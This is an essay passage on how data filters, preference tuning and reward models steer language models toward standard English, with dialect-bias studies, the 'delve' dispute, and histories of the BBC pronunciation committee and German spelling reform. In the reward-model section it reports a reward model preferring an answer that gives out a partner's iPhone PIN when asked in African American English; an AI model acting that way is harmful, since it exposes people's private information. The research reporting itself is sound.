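Removing every page that contains a listed word magnifies small differences in usage. Suppose one group of writers uses a listed word once in 10,000 words and another uses one once in 1,000. If the words occur independently, a 500-word page by the first group has a 0.9999^500, or about 95%, chance of being kept, compared with 0.999^500, or about 61%, for the second. The pages removed from the second group might contain nothing offensive apart from a mild swear word.

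Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what C4's blocklist had removed. They sorted pages by dialect automatically and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6% in White American English. The sorting was imperfect, but its errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. When they grouped a sample of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

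Developers have also used quality filters, which score each text by its resemblance to examples of good writing. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a filter to distinguish ordinary web pages from Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI then weighted the sources, much as Kučera and Francis did. Training used the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web collection, so a sentence from Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as one from that collection.

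Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and tried it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Some of those articles may have been better, but the filter also failed to distinguish reliable news sources from unreliable ones, which suggests it measured style and subject more than accuracy.

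Developers have since changed their filters, so these studies no longer describe current practice. The 2024 project DataComp-LM compared many ways of selecting web text and got its best results with a filter that scored pages by their resemblance to two sets of examples and kept roughly the top 10%. The examples were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models. The resulting text made up about 95% of what the open model OLMo 2 learned from in its first stage of training, according to its developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

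OLMo 2's base model had therefore learned mainly from pages that looked somewhat like a chatbot's answers, before anyone tuned it to answer questions. *The One-Word Census* found that base models already share many favourite words, and this kind of filtering could be one reason. The census didn't test that explanation, and the same words may also be favourites on the unfiltered web.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the methods they found for filtering out harmful text. The methods reduced harmful content, but they also left groups vulnerable to discrimination even less well represented.

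Developers have to choose which text to train on. Much of the web is spam, duplicated text and lists of product names, and a model trained on all of it would mostly learn to imitate those. Even the whole web would leave out what people say aloud or write in private. But developers can publish their filter and report which kinds of writing it removes, just as linguists list the contents of a corpus.

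### Whether a model could simply describe

Even if a developer assembled a corpus that everyone considered fair, usage counts would not determine how often the model should use each variant. If writers use "color" 60% of the time and "colour" 40%, a model that copies these proportions will use "colour" in two answers out of five. Developers often make the choice less random by lowering a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of "color" becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100%.

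A stronger argument for a descriptive model is that it predicts each word from the text before it, not from overall frequencies. "Ain't" is very improbable after "Dear Hiring Manager" but may be quite likely in the middle of a song lyric. The model has in effect learned a separate frequency for each kind of occasion, which brings it much closer to Gove's idea of good English than a dictionary entry can get.

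A model learns what people wrote in each situation, but seldom how readers responded. A corpus usually doesn't show whether a job application annoyed the employer or got the writer an interview. If half of all applicants misuse a word, the model will learn the misuse as normal usage, even though applicants who ask for help want to write better than the typical applicant.

Imitating the context can also produce text the user doesn't want. Someone who writes a request in English with several mistakes may want a letter without any. A base model that continues the text may make more mistakes, since texts that start with errors tend to contain more of them. At other times the context contains too little information to be useful. For example, "Write a note to my neighbour" doesn't indicate the neighbour's age, first language or sense of humour.

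Some texts do record a reaction to usage. Publishers' archives contain manuscripts alongside the edited versions, and a model could learn from these which forms copy editors change and in what kinds of book. The changes would be better evidence about disputed usages than frequency alone, and they would come from people at work instead of people filling in a ballot. But they would still reflect copy editors' opinions, and most copy editors learned what to change from dictionaries and usage guides.

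## Which variety of a language becomes the default

Most usage guides teach only standard English. William Morris, the first editor of the American Heritage Dictionary, presented it as a defense of "linguistic propriety". Anthony Wolk, whose black students used "ain't" as an ordinary word, thought the dictionary treated speakers of nonstandard varieties unjustly, and he accused its usage panel of "linguistic racism".

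David Skinner replied in the Washington Examiner that people buy a desk dictionary for guidance on standard English. This is reasonable, especially as readers interested in dialect have the Dictionary of American Regional English. His argument applies less well to a chatbot, because people use the same chatbot for job applications, jokes and text messages to their cousins, and only some of these call for standard English.

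People who hold the standard-language ideology may not notice that anyone has chosen the default variety. Platzgummer and colleagues link the rise of standard languages to nation-building and colonialism, and trace part of these languages' authority to an ideal of anonymity, in which the standard belongs to nobody in particular. On this view, "ain't" in a letter suggests what kind of person wrote it, but "isn't" does not. One can reject that belief and still find a shared variety useful for writing to strangers.

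### ChatGPT and ten kinds of English

Early versions of ChatGPT strongly favoured standard English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies, such as the missing "a" in the Kenyan English "All I wish you is happy stay".

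Replies to messages in Standard American English had 78% as many of that variety's features as the messages did. The figure was 72% for Standard British English, 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English and 10% for Kenyan English. For the other five varieties, including Scottish and African American English, it was between 2% and 4%.

The British figure is misleadingly high, because all the British grammar that remained in the replies is also used in American English. Spelling is a better test. The share of texts with British spelling was about 40 percentage points lower for replies than for messages.

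Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers to judge the replies. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, the speakers rated replies to the other eight 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. OpenAI never released copies of it from each stage of training, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its preference for standard English came from the corpus, the sample answers or the raters.

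### Ten model families, stage by stage

*Answering in the User's Variety* studies this question in ten families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of tuning. The researchers wrote 287 requests and used rules to turn each into six varieties: British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Each request also had a version in Standard American English. One request comes from a person who can no longer afford theatre tickets for a sister. In the African American English version, the sister "keep dragging me to the movies", and the writer asks whether "y'all" have any tips.

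The researchers measured how far a model matched its user with a convergence ratio. Suppose a request has 5 British spellings per 100 words and its American twin has none. The model's replies have 1 per 100 words for the British version and 0.2 for the American one. The ratio is then:

(1 − 0.2) / (5 − 0) = 0.16

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. The researchers left out any run of four or more words that also appeared in the request, so repeating a phrase like "keep dragging me to" doesn't raise a model's ratio.

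A low spelling ratio doesn't always mean that a model ignored the user. The ratio counts British spellings per 100 words, so a British person's reply would also score low if it used few words like "colour". Changes in the ratio between stages are more informative than its level at any one stage.

The table shows the results for one family, OLMo-2-7B, and for five commercial chatbots that the researchers tested in October 2026.

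| Model | British spelling | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base model | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-2-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| OLMo-2-7B, after preference tuning | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.189 |
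| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

Preference tuning reduced OLMo-2-7B's tendency to match British spelling by about two-thirds, from 0.171 to 0.058. It also made models in all ten families less likely to match an informal style. But OLMo-2-7B still gave more formal replies to formal requests after tuning.

The base model seems to have matched African American English so rarely that later training could reduce this very little, but this depends on how the researchers prompted the model. They also tried 225 real tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. In the chat format that the later versions use, the ratio for these tweets was 0.150 for the base model and 0.009 after preference tuning. So the base model could match the dialect to some extent when given real writing, and later training nearly eliminated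 this.

The tuned models could still produce the dialect. When told that the user wrote in African American English and asked to reply in the same variety, OLMo-2-7B used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text. Without that instruction, it used them at about 1% of the authentic rate.

The commercial chatbots hardly ever matched African American English either, but all five partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin. They may treat Pidgin as a separate language, as they do French. Pidgin has its own international language code, which African American English lacks, and Platzgummer and colleagues argue that varieties without a code are effectively invisible to language technology. Whatever the reason, commercial training evidently doesn't have to suppress every stigmatised variety.

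### Uniform replies and uneven training

The researchers also looked at what preference tuning had favoured, because two models that answer everyone in standard English may have learned different things. They compared two forms of the same reply, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you". For each form, they measured how much the tuning had changed the average log probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words).

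Suppose the user writes in African American English, and tuning changes the figure for the dialect form by −0.05 and for the standard form by +0.01. The dialect form has lost 0.06 relative to the standard form. When the user writes in standard English, the changes are −0.03 and +0.01, so the dialect form has lost 0.04. The researchers call the difference between these two relative changes, −0.02, the matching bonus. It is negative here because tuning discouraged the dialect more when the user wrote in it.

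In OLMo-2-7B, the real bonus was −0.018 for African American English and close to zero for British spelling. After adjusting for each reply's length and its likelihood before tuning, the researchers found that tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. The average gap was 0.020 per token. Over a 100-token reply, this amounts to a factor of e^(0.020 × 100), or about 7, in the odds of a matching reply.

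A bonus of zero is consistent with the fall in British spelling, because it means only that tuning changed the odds of British spelling equally for British and American users. Tuning can make "colour" rarer for everyone without making it especially rare for people who write "colour". It made African American English less likely especially for the people who used it, but this barely shows in the replies because the models rarely used the dialect even before tuning.

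The result for all ten families is weaker than it sounds, partly because the researchers added this comparison after registering their plan. Their registered analysis found the same pattern in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustments, one large model, OLMo-2-32B, showed the opposite pattern.

The comparison also sets spelling against a mixture of grammar and vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that tuning that discouraged all unusual grammar could produce the same gap, even if social prestige played no part. They point out that Singlish particles, which are vocabulary, got the opposite result to British spelling in seven of the ten families. This helps, but a more convincing test would compare the dialect's grammar with prestigious grammar that is equally unusual in America, such as the British "the government are discussing".

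Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected the gap between how well models matched prestigious and stigmatised forms to widen during preference tuning, but it narrowed in all ten families. They also expected models to answer users of stigmatised varieties more formally than equally informal users of standard English. After preference tuning, the replies were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none. These results are evidence against the simple explanation that raters teach models to be cold to low-status speakers. More likely, models learn to use standard English with everyone because nearly all the sample answers and preferred answers are written in it.

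### Reward models and rewritten dialect

Developers who use a reward model may introduce a further bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to rewrite all the text in African American English. They then checked whether 17 popular reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

Accuracy fell in all 17 reward models, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was in standard English, but it scored the answer with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

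All 17 reward models also scored answers in standard English higher than the same answers in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training a language model with them would therefore push it towards standard English, no matter who was asking.

The rewriting may explain some of this. The rules included respellings meant to show pronunciation, which African American English speakers had rated as only moderately natural in an earlier test. Mire and colleagues also tried 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written and translated, mostly tweets. On these, six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher and nine scored the African American one higher. Reward models don't normally score tweets without prompts, so this doesn't cancel the main result. But it leaves open whether they give lower scores to the dialect as people really write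 it.

### Teaching a model to match its user

*Answering in the User's Variety* tried to reverse the pattern in OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, by adding pairs of answers in which the preferred one was a standard reply rewritten in African American English or Singlish. The paper had predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of pairs. It didn't rise with 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs, but did with 60,000, a third of all the preference data. By then the model was also using dialect about once every 175 words with people who had written in standard English.

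They then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs. In half of these, the preferred reply contains about as much dialect as the user's request, and the rejected reply is in standard English. In a quarter, the rejected reply instead has dialect in every sentence, to discourage caricature. In the remaining quarter, the user's request and the preferred reply are both in standard English.

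This worked better. On dialect features the researchers had kept out of the training pairs, the ratio rose to 0.176, compared with 0.002 for a control model. Users of standard English got almost no dialect. But the method failed three of the five tests the researchers had set in advance. Replies to users of African American English contained only about a sixth as much dialect as the requests. When users changed how much dialect they wrote, the replies matched the change less closely than under the cruder method. And when users explicitly asked for standard English, the model still used a dialect feature about every 150 words. That last failure would rule the method out for most products, since a model that keeps using dialect after someone asks it to stop is arguably worse than one that never uses it.

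On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017, just short of the minimum the researchers had set.

### The dispute over "delve"

Some people believe that one stigmatised variety has already shaped how models write. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that an email proposing a project to him had used the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew more than 17 million views and angry replies, many from Nigerians. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, describes the dispute and quotes its main participants.

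A week or so later, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. His explanation was that workers in Nigeria had helped to train ChatGPT, and it had ended up writing slightly like an African. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, made a similar argument on LinkedIn and also wondered whether Nigerian raters had made ChatGPT's emails so polite.

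Ugwuanyi measured how often "delve into" appeared in the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news from English-speaking countries. From 2018 to 2022 it appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words. The rate jumped to 4.68 in 2023, as people took up AI writing tools, and was still 4.38 in 2024. The phrase was most frequent in Asian countries such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in Nigeria or Ghana.

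This is good evidence that "delve" is not distinctively Nigerian. It doesn't quite refute Hern, who was writing about business English rather than news and compared Nigeria with England and the United States. Nigeria can rank below Malaysia and still use the word more than Britain does. To test Hern's claim, someone would have to compare business writing from the three countries produced before 2023, so that AI tools could not have affected it.

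The popular explanation that Nigerian raters taught ChatGPT to use "delve" may be true, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it. Even if Nigerians do use the word more, that wouldn't show that the raters were the cause. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who gave their nationality were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American, and the experiments on preferred words never showed that raters liked "delve".

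Ugwuanyi also objects to Hern's tone. Hern called it the "final indignity" that "If AI-ese sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI-ese." Ugwuanyi takes this to mean that it's undesirable for a machine to sound African. A more charitable reading is that Hern was sorry for the Africans whose English people would now mistake for a machine's, which is the harm Ugwuanyi goes on to describe. It's harder to defend Aggarwal, who wrote a post calling the supposed Nigerian influences "linguistic quirks" and asking readers whether they had removed "peculiar words".

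The people who replied to Graham had learned words like "delve" at school. One pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books use bookish words. Another recalled that teachers used to flog pupils for speaking local languages in class. They now faced suspicion for using the formal English they had learned under these conditions. Others said that some professors in Britain and America already doubted that African students had written their own work.

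These are individual accounts, so we can't tell from them how often such accusations happen. But an example with invented rates shows why people in some countries would be wrongly accused more often than people in others. Suppose "delve" appears in 20% of AI-written emails, 1% of emails that Americans write themselves, and 10% of emails that people write themselves in a country where the word is common. Suppose also that AI writes half of the emails from each country. Of the emails with "delve", AI wrote 20/(20 + 1), or 95%, of the American ones and 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, of the other country's. Someone who learned from American emails to treat "delve" as a sign of AI would wrongly accuse the writers of a third of the other country's emails that contain it. If Hern is right about Nigerian English, "delve" is a particularly poor reason to accuse a Nigerian of using AI.

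### Four possible defaults

A developer could have a model write in one standard everywhere, follow national standards, match each user automatically, or match users only when they ask. Under any of these policies, the model needs to understand every variety its users write in. For example, if a model gives out a PIN because someone left out "is", changing the variety it replies in would not fix that defect.

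Whether the model is replying to users or writing for them also matters. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 black Americans about both. For each of seven settings, participants chose among standard English, African American English, automatic detection, a switch that lets the user decide, and no preference. Standard English and the switch were the most popular choices. People leaned towards standard English for completing their emails but were more open to automatic detection for text messages. The participants came from an online platform and most had attended college, so other speakers might answer differently.

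**Using one standard everywhere** is the easiest policy to apply and check, and users know what they will get. It also suits the formal settings in which many of Sandoval's participants wanted standard English. But the standard would probably be American, and a British pupil who hands in an essay with "color" may lose marks. Ugwuanyi objects that models which treat one kind of English as normal make the others seem less legitimate. This objection is strongest when a model "corrects" people's dialect without being asked, and weaker when a chatbot only answers a message written in dialect in standard English, as a bank might.

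**National standards.** English has good dictionaries for several of its national standards, and matching a user's "colour" carries little risk of caricature. Spanish-speaking countries have academies that coordinate a norm for all of them. But national standards would not have helped Wolk's students, who were American. Such standards also fit some languages badly. Kurdish has more than 40 million speakers across several countries, who speak different varieties and use different spelling systems. Even where a national standard is well established, models may not keep to it. Ugwuanyi cites the linguist Christian Mair's observation that ChatGPT often slips back into American English after a user has asked for British.

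A model could default to the variety the user writes in, much as people often adjust their speech to each other in conversation. Users wouldn't have to ask for their variety, but the model would have to recognise it. *Answering in the User's Variety* used word-and-grammar rules to find dialect in sampled chat requests. The rules flagged 18 requests, and experts confirmed only 3. A large model would probably do better, but some people would still get a dialect they don't speak. Others write in dialect because they're in a hurry, but want a standard answer. Dialect can also cost more, because models split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens and many companies charge by the token.

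The most serious objection is that the imitation may be insulting. When Fleisig and colleagues asked models to imitate the user's style, GPT-4's replies seemed warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18% more stereotyped. Sandoval and colleagues' results were more encouraging. Their 228 black American judges found African American English written by three models about as authentic as transcribed speech, and not mocking.

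The tasks differed, which may explain much of this. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real examples of the dialect and had them continue someone else's interview answer or tweet. Fleisig and colleagues had the models talk to the user. A novelist can imitate a dialect accurately in a book and still offend a stranger by speaking it to them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

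Matching a user's variety on request comes closest to what Sandoval's participants said they wanted, and it avoids surprising anyone with an imitation. But it makes extra work for users of other varieties, who have to ask for what writers of standard English get by default. A vague request also may not be enough. Telling OLMo-2-7B to match the user's style raised its ratio for African American English only from 0.001 to 0.003, while the ratio for British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104.

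Users of stigmatised varieties therefore have to name their dialect, and this has its own risks. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven dialects, including Bavarian, with versions in standard German. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. The bias was stronger when the researchers told a model that someone spoke a dialect than when they only showed it text in the dialect. Asking for a reply in Bavarian might trigger the same bias, although the study didn't test this. Naming a variety can also produce a caricature. Ugwuanyi reports that when a researcher asked ChatGPT-4 for an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it mixed in a lot of Pidgin.

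Several of these researchers say that a variety's speakers should decide how models use it. They are right in one important respect, because speakers can best judge whether an imitation is bad and are the people a bad one would embarrass. But speakers disagree, as Sandoval's survey shows, and a vote would overrule some of them, just as the American Heritage panel did. Mire and colleagues also raise the problem of appropriation, which individual settings can't solve. If a company with no black staff uses African American English to advertise trainers, every speaker of it has a stake in the result, but only the company chooses the setting.

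For private use, a mixture of the four policies seems better than any one of them. A model could follow the user's national spelling, since this is easy to detect and unlikely to offend. It could reply in standard grammar unless the user chooses otherwise, and tell users they have that choice. When it edits someone's own writing, it could leave the dialect alone unless they ask for standard English. For example, if a student asked for help with the commas in a story, the model would correct the commas and keep every "ain't".

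## What gives a language authority the right to decide

If a model keeps every "ain't" in a student's story, it is following a policy that its developer chose and the student probably never saw. Another company could choose differently, and the student might reasonably wonder why either company's opinion should count.

### Mandate, procedure and acceptance

Three tests help to judge whether a body has the right to set a norm. The first is its mandate, which depends on who appointed it and whether they had any authority over the people its rules affect. For example, an employer can tell its staff how to spell in the firm's letters, but not how to spell at home.

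The second test is procedural, and a body passes if it publishes its reasons, records dissent and lets people appeal. These steps don't guarantee a good decision, but they let outsiders find and challenge a bad one.

Acceptance, the third test, means that people follow the norm when they are free to ignore it. It is weak evidence on its own, because people may follow a norm out of habit or because they have never noticed an alternative, and a sensible rule can be unpopular for years.

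A language authority needs to do better on these tests when its rules are harder to ignore. Nobody elected the American Heritage panel, but readers could see its vote and disregard it, while an announcer can't disregard an employer's ruling on how to pronounce a word.

### The BBC rules on pronunciation

The BBC's Advisory Committee on Spoken English is the closest precedent for what AI developers do, because it decided what announcers would say on air. John Reith, the BBC's first managing director, set it up in 1926. *Setting a Standard* (Schwyter, 2008) describes its history using the BBC's archives. Reith told the first members that about half the population listened to broadcasts at one time or another and that many people might copy what they heard. Educated speakers pronounced many common words in different ways, and he wanted announcers to use a single pronunciation of each.

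The six founding members were the Poet Laureate Robert Bridges, the phoneticians Arthur Lloyd James and Daniel Jones, the playwright George Bernard Shaw, the actor Johnston Forbes-Robertson and the essayist Logan Pearsall Smith. Bridges was the chairman and Lloyd James the secretary.

As the announcers' employer, the BBC clearly had the right to tell them how to pronounce a word. The committee's founding statement covered only the London and Daventry stations and disclaimed any wish to impose educated southern English on the northern, Scottish or Irish stations. But less than two weeks after the first official meeting, Reith sent the minutes to every station manager and asked them to carry out the decisions. He exempted outside speakers and told the Scots to go on pronouncing their *r*.

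The BBC also hoped to influence listeners, though it was less open about this. In the foreword to the committee's first pamphlet, which Terra Media reprints as *Broadcast English*, Reith wrote that there had been "no attempt to establish a uniform spoken language". Yet an internal history that Schwyter found in the archives describes the hope of laying "the foundations of a standard pronunciation" for most educated people. Nobody had given the BBC a mandate for that, and listeners who suspected it of trying to teach them how to speak were at least partly right.

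### Published rulings and public complaints

The committee decided by majority vote and at first did many things well. It published its rulings in the *Radio Times*, the BBC's weekly magazine, where readers argued about them for months. One reader, a musician who had lived in Austria, objected to the committee's "Mose-art" for Mozart. Another complained of announcers who said "Indiar" and "weeled". Five outside readers examined the 322 recommendations in the first pamphlet and objected to 99, almost a third. The Society for Pure English printed a commentary on their opinions.

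In 1927, the committee began to separate pronunciations it "definitely recommended" from those it only suggested. From 1930, it treated every new ruling as provisional. It published the ruling, collected criticism, and confirmed or changed the ruling at the next meeting, so any listener could appeal by post.

Some appeals succeeded. In January 1930, after years of letters about "ski", the committee replaced the Norwegian "shee" with "skee". It changed back in 1934 after more letters, this time in favour of "shee". "Garage" had a French ending at first, became "gárredge" around the end of 1930, and according to the encyclopedia entry *BBC English* regained the French ending in 1935. The biologist Julian Huxley, secretary of the Zoological Society, had been on the committee for two years and had to write about half a dozen letters before it dropped "Zulojical Gardens" in December 1937.

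The committee could also have a good reason to refuse an appeal. Unilever, which made margarine, asked the committee to recommend a hard *g*, citing the word's derivation and educated usage. The members replied that people who bought and sold margarine commonly used a soft *g*, and kept their ruling.

The reversals on "ski" show that the committee was responsive, but also that it had little evidence to guide it. People who write to a magazine about pronunciation are not a fair sample of listeners, just as people who click a thumbs-down button on a chatbot's answer are not a fair sample of users. After each ruling, the listeners who disliked it had more reason to write, so if the committee had simply followed its letters, it could have kept changing its mind indefinitely.

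### Votes carried by one

Majority voting caused more serious trouble. By 1929 some members were often absent, and half of the six may have missed meetings where the committee decided pronunciations. If only three came, two votes were enough to fix a pronunciation for every announcer.

The BBC responded by adding members in 1929 and a larger number in 1934. It also created a paid subcommittee of four language specialists, who made recommendations before the full committee voted. Schwyter (2015), in *The Early BBC on the Vexed Question of Pronunciation*, counts 18 other members by October 1938, among them an art historian, a headmaster and a society hostess who wrote memoirs. Linguism's *The BBC and its Pronunciation Unit*, by a former head of the BBC's pronunciation staff, puts the eventual total at thirty.

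A larger committee was no more decisive. At a meeting in November 1935, it passed one decision after another by a single vote, and three by the chairman's casting vote. Shaw wrote to Reith that the BBC should stop certifying pronunciations as standard based on such narrow majorities. He called the new committee "a ghastly failure" and proposed "an age limit of 30, and a few taxi drivers on it".

Adding taxi drivers would have made the committee more representative, but the votes would still have been close, because educated people were divided over these words and any fair panel would have been too. Henry Wyld, one of the specialists, wanted to allow alternative pronunciations. Lloyd James objected that "then a Committee is not necessary". He was probably right about common words, but that is a better reason to do without the committee than to reject the alternatives.

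In 1937, the BBC stopped routinely publishing the rulings. Its chairman explained that the public "persistently misunderstands its motive", and announcers would get private instructions from then on. This made the BBC look less like a dictator of usage, but it also made the rulings harder to challenge. Listeners could still hear "shee" on the air, but they could no longer count on reading that a committee had chosen it, or when the committee would reconsider.

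### What listeners and announcers accepted

Announcers did not follow all the rulings, in some cases because they couldn't. At its first official meeting, the committee asked southern speakers to give some sound to the *r* in "fire" and to keep a trace of the original vowel in unstressed syllables, so that "parody" would not become "parehdy". In 1934 it conceded that southern announcers couldn't pronounce this *r* and that very few English-born speakers kept the vowel. *BBC English* lists other recommendations that had no lasting effect, such as "kwondáiry" for "quandary", and a few that survived, such as a long *e* in "centenary".

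The committee did much better with place names. It sent 1,946 letters to postmasters, vicars and other educated residents of the villages in its card index, and received replies to about 94% of them. A full-page appeal in the *Radio Times* in 1929 brought in some 1,500 more letters and cards. The resulting pamphlet gave the local pronunciation in a separate column where it differed from the one for announcers. For Daventry, it gave "Dávventry" for announcers and "Dáyntry" as the old local form.

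Linguism explains this success by saying that names have owners. If the people of a village agree on how to say its name, an outsider has good reason to follow them. Sometimes they disagree, as in Shrewsbury, but it is still clear whom to ask. For ordinary words like "ski" and "garage", there is no such group to ask.

The full committee last met in December 1938, and the BBC suspended it when war broke out. Two linguists and a clerk took over, and their office became the Pronunciation Unit. By 2004, the unit's database held more than 200,000 entries, mostly names and specialist terms. The unit has kept the part of the committee's job where there was usually an answer to find. Its staff research how the people concerned say a name and advise broadcasters, who are free to ignore the advice.

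### The German spelling reform

The reformers of German spelling had a much stronger mandate than the BBC committee, because elected governments appointed them and spelling was already a matter for the state. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, recounts the history in *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 14. Juli 1998*. An official conference agreed on common rules in 1901. In 1955, the education ministers of West Germany's states decided that schools should follow the *Duden*, a commercial dictionary, wherever those rules left a doubt. Governments had found this convenient, and it let a private publisher decide many spellings for four decades.

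In 1987 the ministers asked a research institute in Mannheim for proposals. The first set included "Keiser" for "Kaiser" (emperor) and "Bot" for "Boot" (boat), and caused such an outcry that the reformers dropped the most disliked changes. Thirty associations attended a hearing in 1993. Eight countries signed the final version on 1 July 1996. Schools were to teach it from August 1998, and until July 2005 teachers would mark the old spellings as outdated instead of wrong.

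The changes were modest. A double *s* replaced *ß* after a short vowel, as in "Fluss" (river), and many compound verbs became two words, so that "radfahren" (to cycle) became "Rad fahren". The ministers calculated that, apart from the change to *ß*, the reform affected about 0.5% of the vocabulary.

Many Germans were furious anyway. Citizens formed groups to stop the reform, parents sued, and in December 1997 the main German-language news agencies decided not to adopt the new spellings for the time being. In January 1998 a commission of experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland suggested allowing many old spellings alongside the new ones. Senior officials from the education ministries rejected this in February so that the rules could take effect on time. In March the federal parliament declared in a resolution that "the language belongs to the people".

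### What the court decided

The parents of two primary-school pupils in Schleswig-Holstein brought the case that reached judgment. They argued that such an important change needed a law passed by parliament, and that the reform would steer everyone's language even though it formally bound only schools and public offices.

The court unanimously rejected the complaint in July 1998. It held that the state may regulate spelling in schools, and may change spelling as well as record existing usage. It found that the differences between the old and new spellings were too small to need a special law, and that education ministries were better equipped than parliaments to judge how children learn to write. The federal government's *Bericht zur Neuregelung der deutschen Rechtschreibung* (1999) reports that the court also answered the parliamentary slogan, saying that even if the language doesn't belong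 to the state, the state can still regulate how people use it, as it does with other things it doesn't own.

The judges wrote that the reform was legally binding only in schools and that everyone else remained free to write as before. They saw no sign that people who kept the old spellings would lose social standing, even after 2005.

This account of the law is sound, but it understates the parents' second argument, because a default can spread a norm through a whole population without forcing any adult to follow it. Once every pupil learns "Fluss", an adult who writes "Fluß" will eventually look old-fashioned, and schoolbook publishers had no real choice but to change.

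Two months after the judgment, voters in Schleswig-Holstein chose to keep the old spelling in their schools, even though the ministry had a clear legal mandate to change it. Publishers had already converted the textbooks, so teachers had to teach the old spelling from books that used the new one. The state could not keep a spelling of its own, and its parliament brought back the new rules the following year.

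### The newspapers' return to the old spelling

Most newspapers adopted the reform in 1999, with some changes of their own. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* gave it up a year later. In August 2004 two of the largest publishers, Axel Springer and Spiegel, announced that they would do the same, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* joined them. DW's *Major German Media Reject Spelling Reform* (2004) quotes their chiefs as saying that "Orthography should follow these changes and not prescribe them."

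Both sides claimed public acceptance, and Blätter's *Rechtschreibreformdebatte* (2004) prints their statements together. The publishers pointed to surveys in which most people rejected the reform, and said their titles reached about 60% of the population. The education ministers replied that about 12.5 million pupils had learned the new rules since 1998 with almost no problems.

Neither the 60% nor the 12.5 million is good evidence. The pupils had no choice, and few people choose a tabloid for its spelling. The surveys were more relevant, but someone who told a pollster that the reform was a mistake may still not have wanted to reverse it after schools had taught it for six years. The premiers of the German states evidently thought reversal would be worse, since they confirmed in October 2004 that the reform would go ahead, as DW reported in *New German Spelling Rules to be Kept, Mostly*.

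Powerful people had refused to follow official spelling before. The Austrian Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Sprache und Recht* (2007) reports that Bismarck threatened to fine his officials if they used the Prussian education minister's new spelling rules.

### A broader council

The governments kept the reform but replaced the commission of 12 experts in charge of it with the Council for German Orthography, which first met in December 2004. The council has 40 members. Germany has 18 seats, Austria and Switzerland have nine each, and Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, South Tyrol and the German-speaking community of Belgium have one each, though Luxembourg's member has no vote. The members include both scholars and people who work with language.

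The council's statute, the *Statut des Rats für deutsche Rechtschreibung* (2005), sets out a procedure that would have prevented several of the BBC committee's troubles. A proposal needs the support of two thirds of the members, so a majority of one can't change a spelling. Dissenting members submit their opinions in writing. The council reports to the governments about every five years. It has to justify its proposals, and it should first hear from teachers, parents and others affected by them. A proposal binds schools and public offices only once the governments adopt it, and the governments have to consult the council before deciding anything different.

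The procedure has gaps. Meetings are normally closed, nobody has a legal right to a hearing, and the governments control appointments. Still, a teacher who dislikes a rule can find out who proposed it and why, and which elected politicians approved it.

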